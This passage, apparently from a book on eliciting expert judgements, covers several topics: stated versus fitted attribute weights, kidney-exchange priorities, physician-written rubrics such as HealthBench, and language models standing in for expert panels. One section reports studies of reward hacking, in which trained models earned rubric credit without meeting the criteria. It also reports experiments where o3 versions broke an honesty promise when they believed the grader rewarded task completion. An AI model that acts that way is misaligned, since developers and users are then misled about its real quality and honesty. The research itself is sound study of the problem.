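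They also ran an experiment in which the true weights were known. Nine students saw the ratings of 100 imaginary diamonds, each from 0 to 10, and guessed each price. After every guess, the computer displayed the true price, which came from this formula:

price = 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carats + 500 + random error

The students then ranked the four attributes and gave ratio weights. John and Edwards valued the diamonds using these stated weights and correlated the results with valuations from the true weights. The median correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.97 for weights fitted to the students' guesses and 0.76 for equal weights. Three of the nine students did worse. Their guesses showed they had learned the formula, but all three ranked cut first, perhaps because of their beliefs about real diamonds.

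A correlation of 0.94 can be reached without knowing the weights precisely. A student who put the four attributes in the right order and calculated the weights with the first ranking formula above would have scored about 0.97. The experiment therefore shows that most of the students knew roughly what mattered most, but little about how precisely they knew the weights.

Eight more students learned other formulas. For four of them, diamonds with good colour usually had good clarity too, and the stated weights again worked very well. For the other four, diamonds with good colour usually had poor clarity, and those with a good cut were usually small. Two students in this second group never learned the formula, and the group's results were inconclusive. This is unfortunate because serious options usually involve such conflicts.

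A taught formula also differs from a real value. The students were in a sense reporting a fact about the computer's formula, which they could discover from the feedback they received on every trial. No computer displays how bad it really is to miss a case. John and Edwards claim only that accuracy in the laboratory is necessary for accuracy in more complex and emotional settings. The experiment does count against Nisbett and Wilson's suggestion that professionals who state accurate weights are reciting rules they were taught, because nobody had given the students a rule in words.

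Later studies used people's own preferences. Reilly and Doherty (1992) found that people could pick out the weights fitted to their own judgments from a set that included other people's. An analyst could check fitted weights the same way, by showing physicians several sets and asking which is theirs.

The largest test so far is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, which differed on nine attributes, and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, the stated weights correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. When Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted 0.44 on average. Other participants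 saw all of one person's choices and earned money for guessing that person's weights accurately, but they did clearly worse than the person who had made the choices. So people seem to know something about their own weights that they can't infer just from observing their choices.

Part of the improvement on older results may come from better models of how people decide. Only 40% of the participants combined all the attributes in a weighted sum, while the others used shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed everyone used the weighted sum, which could make accurate reports look wrong. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* had already found that stated and fitted weights gave very similar predictions for people whose stated policies were close to a weighted sum.

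Two features of the study limit what it implies for elicitation. Morris and colleagues told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and asked them about it immediately afterwards. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits they measured predicted it. An analyst therefore can't tell who has good self-insight without comparing each person's stated weights with some of their choices.

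Moral choices may be harder to describe. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people decided which of two patients should get a kidney. Many thought weighing the patients' features best described their reasoning, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that the people who answered most consistently named more features as relevant than the very few they used.

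People can also know what they want without knowing which measurable features produce it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses data from 1,396 people who said how much they cared about seven qualities of AI responses, such as being factual, and then rated responses from 21 language models. People who cared more about a quality didn't reward the text features the researchers chose to represent it, but they did give slightly higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. Longer responses also got higher ratings, although the survey never asked about length. An engineer who applies people's stated weight for "factual" to a count of names and numbers may therefore misrepresent them, even if they reported their priorities correctly.

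### How the question changes the answer

People often don't adjust their weights for the range, even when the analyst states it. In a 1993 experiment by von Nitzsch and Weber, importance weights changed much less than the ranges did. A physician who gives missed cases a weight of 0.9 would probably give a similar weight whether the settings differed by 20 missed cases or by 5.

Splitting an aim tends to raise its weight. Suppose the clinic's physicians rank needless X-rays first and missed cases second. The first ranking formula gives them weights of 0.67 and 0.33. If the analyst divides missed cases into those in older and younger patients, and the physicians rank these second and third, needless X-rays get 0.50 and the two kinds of missed case get 0.33 and 0.17. Missed cases now have half the total weight, although nobody's priorities have changed. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found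 in 1988 that people make a similar error when they assign weights themselves. Whoever writes the list of aims can therefore influence the result, deliberately or not. The analyst can avoid the problem by asking for the weight of the whole aim first and dividing it afterwards.

Even small changes in format can affect the weights people give. *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods* (Bottomley, Doyle and Green, 2000) compared rating each attribute separately with dividing a fixed number of points among the attributes. The two methods look similar but produced very different sets of weights.

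People may often have no exact weight in mind and form one in response to the question. The best-known evidence is that many people would rather have a 90% chance of $10 than a 10% chance of $100, but would ask a higher price for the second bet. One explanation is that prices and prizes are both in dollars, so people give the prize more weight when they have to name a price. If so, pricing out could give cost too much weight compared with a method that doesn't mention money.

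No neutral question will remove these effects, but an analyst can ask in two ways and show people where their answers conflict. The analyst can also work out how much the conflict matters. In the clinic's example, the middle setting is best whenever a missed case is as bad as 8 to 24 needless X-rays. Physicians who answer 9 to one question and 14 to the other don't need to resolve the difference, because both answers fall in that range. They do need to resolve it if they answer 9 and 7, because 7 falls outside the range.

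### Laypeople's values in a kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm searches for the best set of swaps, often using priority weights that a committee has set ad hoc. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) got such weights from laypeople instead.

One hundred people recruited online first named patient attributes that a policy for allocating kidneys should and shouldn't take into account. They named age, health-related behaviour and general health most often, though age had an advantage because the survey gave it as an example. A new group of 289 people then saw eight patient profiles in all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get the kidney.

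| Age | Drinks | Skin cancer | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | no | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | no | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | no | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | no | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

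The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing patient i over patient j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), where pᵢ is patient i's score. This is the logistic formula again, with the logarithm of the score as the patient's value. The probability of choosing the top profile over the second is 1 / 1.236, or 81%.

Freedman and colleagues also fitted a model with one weight per attribute. In it, a history of skin cancer appears to multiply a patient's score by 0.29, heavy drinking by 0.13 and being 70 by 0.09. The published table lists some of these scores against the wrong profiles, but these multipliers are the only reading that fits both the arithmetic and the participants' choices. The error didn't affect their simulations, which used the scores in the table above, but in a real exchange it would reverse the order of some patients.

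The top score is more than four times the next one, which means that few people would choose the second patient over the first, not that saving the first is four times as important. Freedman and colleagues also didn't ask respondents whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another. They therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of that size with the highest total score.

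They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62% of patients found a match whether or not the scores were used. Every profile had about the same chance without the scores, but when they were used, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change was among pairs with blood types that are hard to match, since other pairs usually find a match anyway.

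When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on, in the same order, the matches barely changed. Many ties probably come down to choosing one patient over another, in which case only the order counts. People therefore need only rank the options for tie-breaking, but a ranking isn't enough for the clinic's choice of settings, where changing the exchange rate from 9 to 7 changes the decision.

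### Whose values an expert may speak for

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants may not represent the public and had no expert advice, for example about the prognosis for a patient whose skin cancer is in remission. They would involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, but leave the right mix open. They also doubt that medical training helps much in judging how important it is that a patient has small children.

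Their study suggests a way to divide the work. Physicians can supply the ranges and point out when two aims on the list overlap. But the exchange rate between missed cases and needless X-rays affects patients, who bear the consequences of both, and whoever pays for the X-rays. Physicians also have their own interests, since they may be blamed for a missed case but rarely for a needless X-ray.

An expert can still set a value weight legitimately if the people affected, or an institution that answers to them, have given the expert that task. The Los Angeles board members could weigh the aims of desegregation because voters had elected them to make such decisions, not because they knew more about schools than anyone else. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, from the British civil service's Government Analysis Function, likewise asks analysts to elicit the preferences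 of the "decision stakeholders".

Even when the public is asked for its preferences, someone still has to decide which of them an algorithm may act on. Freedman and colleagues considered any attribute that more people had proposed than rejected. Criminal record qualified, with 9 people proposing it and 4 rejecting it, and was left out only because they kept just the three most popular attributes.

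## Expert-written rubrics for language models

Experts can specify what a large language model's responses should be like, but they can't supply its parameters, because there are billions and no single one has a meaning that a physician could judge. The experts write a rubric, a list of criteria with points, and developers use another language model, the grader, to check which criteria each response meets. Developers use the score to test the model or to train it. The criteria affect the model's parameters only indirectly, and only when developers train on the score.

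The usual formula is

score = points earned / positive points available

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of a medical test for language models, illustrates this with a 45-year-old woman whose doctor wants to start her on insulin. She is afraid of needles, worries about low blood sugar, and asks what she should know.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 |
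| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends consulting a professional about the dose | 4 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex technical explanation | −2 |

The sample response meets the first four criteria and avoids both faults, so it scores 22/22, or 1. If it had invented a medical fact, it would have scored 14/22, or 0.64. An accurate response that left out monitoring and needles would score 9/22, or 0.41. Anyone who thinks the invented fact is worse than the two omissions would have to raise its penalty from 8 points to more than 13.

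The points are value weights, and the score is an additive value model in which a response either meets a criterion or doesn't. A response's strengths can therefore make up for a serious fault. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper presenting a Chinese medical benchmark, calls this kind of scoring compensatory and uses thresholds instead.

### HealthBench and its grader

In May 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, which contains 5,000 health conversations. Language models generated most of the conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the median conversation has 11 criteria. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria", on which physicians largely agreed, recur across many. By Inspect Evals' count, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy and 8% the quality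 of communication.

Physicians who answered without AI scored 0.13. Those with access to OpenAI's April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3, scored 0.48, and the models alone scored 0.49. The low score without AI probably reflects the format more than medical knowledge, because physicians tend to write short responses and a long response has more chances to meet 11 criteria. A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases from clinicians' own queries, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the benchmark's score is adjusted for length.

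HealthBench's grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. To check it, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician judgements of whether a response met one of the consensus criteria, and compared them with the grader's using macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the label "met" and one for "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" labels that physicians agreed with and the share of physicians' "met" labels that the grader matched. Averaging the two scores matters because physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. A grader that always chose "met" would agree with them in 77% of cases, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

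As a grader, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 responses and got 0.707. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the topic, so the grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves. That is a low standard, and a grader can meet it while making mistakes no physician would make.

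Scores from different graders aren't always comparable. OpenAI reported a score of 0.60 for its o3 model, but Inspect Evals got about 0.51 using a cheaper grader and 250 of the conversations. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.32 with both graders on the full set.

### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the same 60,896 judgements. They define a case as one criterion applied to one response. Most cases were judged by two physicians, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

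The variance in the labels has three parts. The physician's identity explains 2.4%, which means few physicians are consistently strict or lenient. The criterion explains 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% is specific to individual cases.

This remainder includes both noise in physicians' judgement and real differences in quality between responses, but Borgohain and Mariathas treat it all as noise. Their model has no term for the response, so the difference between a good response that both physicians pass and a bad one that both fail adds to the remainder. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. If two physicians give different labels 22% of the time, the variance within cases is half of that, 0.11, or about 60% of the total variance of 0.18. About 23% then comes from differences between responses that physicians agree on.

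Disagreement about the same response is still the largest part, and excluding unusual physicians hardly reduces it. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed seven outliers' judgements, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. In Cooke's panels, by contrast, some experts were far better than others, and giving those experts more weight helped. However, physicians who are equally strict may not be equally competent, and HealthBench has no known answers against which to test their competence.

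Missing information matters more. In a separate process, physicians had marked which conversations lacked context or were ambiguously worded. Physicians disagreed on 28% of the cases from these conversations, 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. An incomplete question causes the same problem here as it did for the surgeons who were asked to estimate a risk of death without a time period. But these markings explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even if the conversations were complete.

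The wording of the criteria had a smaller effect. Three language models classified about 70% of the criteria as normative, meaning they call for a judgement of what is appropriate. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria with more normative language, which explained about 1% of the variation. It isn't clear how much of the rest comes from individual physicians' inconsistency, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

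### Testing a rubric against its author's choice

A rubric, like a stated value weight, can fail to express what its author wants. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, which evaluates Hyperscribe, a system that turns recorded conversations between clinicians and patients into chart entries. Hyperscribe's maker, Canvas Medical, funded the study and employs or contracts several of the authors.

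Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, 736 from real encounters and 87 synthetic. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of the system, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote a rubric, typically with five criteria. A language model used the rubric to score both notes three times. The rubric counted only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

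Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 (53%) passed. Shah and colleagues used 1,646 of these, two per case from different clinicians. Many of the failures may have come from notes that were too similar. One clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference". Others may have come from vague criteria or the grader's mistakes, and the test can't separate these causes.

Under the rubrics in use, the preferred note typically scored 83 points higher than the worst one on a 100-point scale. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the rubrics capture the judgement of the clinicians who wrote them. But selection guarantees part of the gap, since the researchers had discarded every rubric that ranked the two notes the wrong way round. The clinicians had also seen both notes before they wrote the criteria. As with performance weights, testing a method on the same data used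 to develop it overstates how well it works. A stricter test would show the clinician two new notes and check whether the rubric predicts which one they prefer.

### Rubrics that a model writes

Shah and colleagues also had o3 write a rubric for each case from the same transcript and history, without the test on the best and worst notes. They then compared how different rubrics ranked the same ten notes, using Kendall's tau. Ten notes form 45 pairs. Two rubrics agree on a pair if they put the same note first. Without ties,

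tau = (pairs they agree on − pairs they disagree on) / all pairs

so identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0. A tau of 0.42 means the rubrics agree on about 32 of the 45 pairs and disagree on 13.

| Version of the system | Median score | Tau, two clinicians | Tau, clinician and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
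| 3 | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. This is partly because the clinicians' agreement fell, which Shah and colleagues attribute to scores near the ceiling. From version 5 on, at least a quarter of the notes got full marks. When most notes are good, their order depends on small differences, so a low tau doesn't mean the clinicians have become less consistent.

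They add that agreement with the model's rubrics held steady or rose, and conclude that those rubrics improved. That conclusion is hard to accept because o3 wrote only one rubric per case, 823 in all, so the rubrics seem to have stayed the same while the notes changed. Clinicians wrote their criteria after seeing particular notes, and may have targeted faults that later versions of the notes no longer had. Every rubric also had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating the chart. Since rubrics had a median of five criteria, these two could account for much of the agreement.

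Tau also doesn't measure how strict a rubric is. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which compares model-written and expert rubrics in finance, therefore also reports the average difference in scores. That difference would matter to a clinic that released a system only if it scored above 90%.

Each accepted rubric from a clinician took about 18 minutes of work, or $29.50, while one from o3 cost about $0.02. But model-written rubrics can do much worse on other tasks. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses in which the worse one often looked better, for example because it was longer. Language models that judged the pairs with their own rubrics agreed with human preferences about 58% of the time. Human-written rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

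These pairs were deliberately hard, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary ones. The models mostly missed requirements that the instruction only implied. A walking tour for elderly people needs rest stops, for example, even if nobody asks for them. Checking a note against a transcript involves fewer such requirements, which may explain why o3 did better at it.

### Training on rubrics

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, the grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The older method uses preference pairs, in which people choose the better of two responses. Developers then fit a reward model that predicts these choices, often with the Bradley–Terry formula that Freedman and colleagues used for kidney patients.

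A preference pair records which response is better but not why, and experts often disagree on the choice itself. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), two experts agreed on 71% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives the most direct comparison of checklists and reward models as training signals. A large model wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions and graded a smaller model's responses against them. Training with these grades raised the smaller model's score on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training with two existing reward models instead gave 82.0% and 83.5%. When the same large model graded responses without a checklist, training lowered the score to 76.1%, so the checklists themselves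 made a difference. Checklist training improved results on all five tests, though one of the reward models did much better on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. Because no experts took part, the results support the checklist format but don't show whether expert knowledge helps. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) similarly found that rubrics worked better than having the grader give one overall rating.

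In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians chose the better of two responses to each of 7,034 medical questions, and GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric based on the majority's choice. One physician then proposed corrections and another reviewed them, for up to three rounds, until both agreed. The whole process took about five minutes of physicians' time per question. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on the drafts and on the corrected versions. They also distilled the corrected rubrics into 119 general principles, which GPT-5.1 used to write rubrics for the same questions and then for 16,872 more.

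| Training rubrics | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| Model's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| From the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| From the principles, more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

Most of the gain came from the drafts. The physicians' corrections added 4.1 points on HealthBench but only 1.7 on its hardest conversations, and the safety score was lower with the corrections than without them. These figures understate the physicians' contribution because the drafts already drew on their choices.

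Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, reduced HealthBench's criteria for one type of task to 29 reusable ones. For each question, a language model selects the relevant criteria, about 11 on average, and all of them count equally. On new conversations of the same type, models trained this way did about as well as models trained on the physicians' own rubrics, which give each criterion its own points. As with Dawes's equally weighted formulas, which also did well, choosing the right criteria may matter more than the exact points. A small model scored 0.345 with the selected criteria but only 0.051 with all 29.

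Neither ClinAlign nor Health-SCORE includes a model trained on the physicians' preference pairs alone, so we don't know whether physicians' time is better spent on rubrics or on choosing between responses. Both studies also measure success mainly by having a model grade responses against other rubrics, so part of the improvement could be skill at getting high scores from graders.

### Satisfying the grader instead of the intent

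Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. Three leading models from different companies checked the criteria for which the small model had just begun to receive credit. In medicine, the share of this new credit that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

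Both graders wrongly gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, merely implied the required statement, or covered the right topic without making the specific point. Splitting compound criteria, as Zhang and colleagues require their annotators to do, should help with the first of these mistakes.

A better grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three checkers preferred the trained model's responses on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's responses on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained about 1 point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and only 9% penalized faults or required the grader to verify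 facts. Language models wrote these rubrics, but HealthBench's physicians also put 76% of the weight on including things.

Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and that the checkers are models too. Still, the explanation is plausible, because a physician can list what a response about insulin should mention, but not every way it could mislead. In the checklist study, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, which is a simpler form of the problem. The study added a criterion to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without unnecessary information. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each training step, so that the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice. Preference pairs don't avoid the problem either. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier work in which training too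 long against a reward model made responses worse.

A model can exploit a grader's mistakes without having a concept of a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models also act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards. They took an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others learned the reverse. In the test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

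The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Training had apparently made the model much more responsive to what the grader supposedly rewarded, even when its developers wanted something else. Højmark and colleagues studied graders in general, not rubrics, and these versions of o3 were never released. But the result bears on any rubric used as a training signal. As long as the rubric agrees with the physicians, a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that aims to do what the physicians want, so the score can't be used to distinguish them.

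### Safeguards compared with probability elicitation

Studies of rubrics have adopted some of the safeguards from protocols for eliciting probabilities:

| Safeguard for probabilities | Nearest equivalent for rubrics |
|---|---|
| Experts answer separately first | Two authors work independently in the studies by Shah and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues |
| Experts see one another's reasons and revise | A second physician reviews each correction in the study by Lyu and colleagues |
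| The analyst records remaining disagreement | Shah and colleagues keep both rubrics; the other two studies keep one agreed version |
| The analyst compares stated weights with choices | The rubric has to rank its author's preferred note above the worst one |
| Calibration questions test the experts | None |

Zhang and colleagues have their annotators write the criteria without seeing any responses, so that they can't tailor the criteria to a response they favour. But comparing responses first helps rubric writers notice faults they would not have thought of. One way to get both benefits is to write the rubric blind, then revise it after seeing a few responses and record each change.

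None of these studies uses a method like swing weighting to elicit the points. The range problem is less serious here, because each criterion is either met or not, and the author only has to judge how much that difference matters. The splitting problem remains. A physician who replaces the 7-point criterion on safety monitoring with three criteria worth 4 points each raises the weight of safety monitoring from 7 to 12, perhaps without intending to. Showing the author the total points for each aim would reveal this.

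These studies also rarely include training for the people who apply the criteria, although *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites research on educational assessment in which rubrics often needed calibration sessions or worked examples before different raters applied them the same way. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that having a model clarify the wording made model graders agree more with one another but not with people, so it is no substitute for training.

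The lack of calibration questions is partly unavoidable, since there is no known answer to how many points a fear of needles deserves. But many criteria contain factual claims that an analyst could test. Suppose the clinic's physicians give a response 5 points for recommending a chest X-ray to a patient with crackles and a fever. This criterion combines a fact, the patient's 17% risk of pneumonia, with a value, the clinic's 10% threshold. If the clinic later decides that a missed case is as bad as 4 needless X-rays instead of 9, the threshold rises to 20% and the criterion rewards the wrong advice. Someone reading the rubric could notice this only if the physicians had written both numbers next to the criterion.

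## Language models in place of human experts

A clinic that can't get a lung specialist's time could ask a language model the same questions. For the question about crackles and pneumonia, the model returns a probability, a range and a paragraph of reasons, much as a specialist would. But the probability comes from billions of parameters that a developer fitted to text, so it is a learned estimate in the form of an expert judgement. The text probably includes studies like van Vugt's as well as textbooks and physicians' opinions, and nobody can tell how much each contributed to the estimate. With a formula fitted to records, an analyst can at least look up which patients supplied the data.

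Language models are attractive substitutes for human experts because they are faster and cheaper. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates that one risk model requires up to a month of part-time work from human experts. *Scalable Delphi* reran the questions from such a model with simulated experts in about 11 minutes, for $11.

### A prior from a hundred phrasings

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, use a language model to supply priors for formulas like van Vugt's. They write a task description in two parts, the role the model should play and the request. A language model rephrases each part ten times, and pairing every version of one part with every version of the other gives 100 prompts. For each prompt, the model returns a mean and a standard deviation for the weight of every variable. The prior is a mixture of the 100 resulting normal distributions,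 which the analyst then updates with the available records.

Suppose one phrasing gives a weight for crackles of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and another gives 0.8 and 0.5. An equal mixture has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. The mixture widens when the answers disagree, as it does with a panel of people, but here the disagreement reflects only the effect of wording. If all 100 phrasings produce the same mistake, the prior will be narrow and wrong.

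Capstick and colleagues compared these priors with an uninformative one, which gives every weight a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their best test used private data from the homes of 78 people with dementia, including 371 days labelled by urine sample as infection or no infection. The elicited priors gave better predictions at every sample size. With these priors and about 15 labelled days, the model reached its best accuracy 220 days earlier in the study than with the uninformative prior.

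The results on four public medical data sets are weaker evidence, because GPT-3.5-turbo could reproduce the first rows of two of them exactly. It couldn't complete random rows, and Capstick and colleagues think memorisation had little effect. Still, if a model was trained on published analyses of some patients, those patients may be counted twice, once in the prior and again in the records. The results also varied between models. For heart disease, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly returned the uninformative prior, while GPT-4-turbo's priors helped. For diabetes, a small DeepSeek model's prior did worse than the uninformative one. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

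None of these tests included priors from human experts. Capstick and colleagues cite Selby and colleagues, who compared priors from four language models with priors elicited from people using SHELF and found significant differences. So a language model's prior is usually better than none, but it isn't clear how it compares with a specialist's.

A model's stated priors can also differ from the ones it uses, just as people's stated weights can differ from their choices. Capstick and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo predict cases directly, fitted a formula to the predictions, and compared the formula's weights with the model's stated priors. The differences ranged from 0.15 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. Here the stated priors seem to be the better guide, since the weights behind the direct predictions were often close to zero. In an artificial task, the model predicted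 badly even though the prompt contained the exact formula.

### A simulated Delphi panel

*Scalable Delphi* simulates a whole panel of experts. Five copies of a language model receive the same evidence but different personas, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate, a range and reasons. Another copy acts as the mediator between rounds.

The method is meant for quantities that nobody can observe, so its developers tested it on similar ones with known answers. They took the published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and had the panel estimate it from the others. In this one-round test, panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. Predicting the average of the other agents gave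 errors of 12 to 20 points. Memory doesn't explain the difference, because the models' errors were 13 to 19 points when they had to recall one benchmark's results without seeing the others.

These are good results, but the task was fairly easy because the panel had a table of similar results and mainly had to place one more agent in it. One rationale, for example, ranked GPT-4o below two stronger models and above a weaker one. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. An analyst who wants to estimate how many criminal groups will adopt AI has no table of similar results to work from.

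The panellists' ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The prompts asked for plausible ranges without specifying a confidence level, so these results don't prove overconfidence, but an analyst shouldn't treat the ranges as 90% ranges.

### Human and simulated panels on one risk model

Researchers who model the risks of AI have used human and simulated panels side by side. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* divides a harm scenario into factors:

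expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of individual steps, such as getting into the network. Analysts first estimate every factor for a world without AI, mostly from past incidents. Experts then use the IDEA protocol to estimate how AI would change each factor. They see a benchmark task and assume it is the hardest one the attackers' AI system can solve. There are five tasks of increasing difficulty, so each factor gets five estimates.

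*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used language models as simulated experts for nine scenarios. Nine of the 43 human experts invited made estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Five personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 made estimates for the same scenario, and only simulated experts did so for the other eight.

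The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the factors are multiplied together, so if three factors are each 55% too low, the product is too low by a factor of 11. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

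The human estimates aren't a reliable standard either. One expert gave a number three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI system, which makes little sense because that system can do everything the weaker one can.

An analyst can't fix the simulated estimates by scaling them up, because the direction of the gap depends on the model. *Scalable Delphi* put the same ransomware questions to two other models. These are the panels' median answers for the most capable AI system:

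| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Claude Opus 4.1. The written reasons don't explain the gap between the two models, since both simulated panels cited the same obstacles, such as law enforcement, about equally often.

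Agreement with experts is also weak evidence when the experts disagree. In an earlier study by Murray's team, two human panels estimated the chance that criminals with AI could develop a piece of malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's answers differed from one panel's by only 5.0 points on average, so they differed from the other's by at least 11.6.

### What the risk estimates decide

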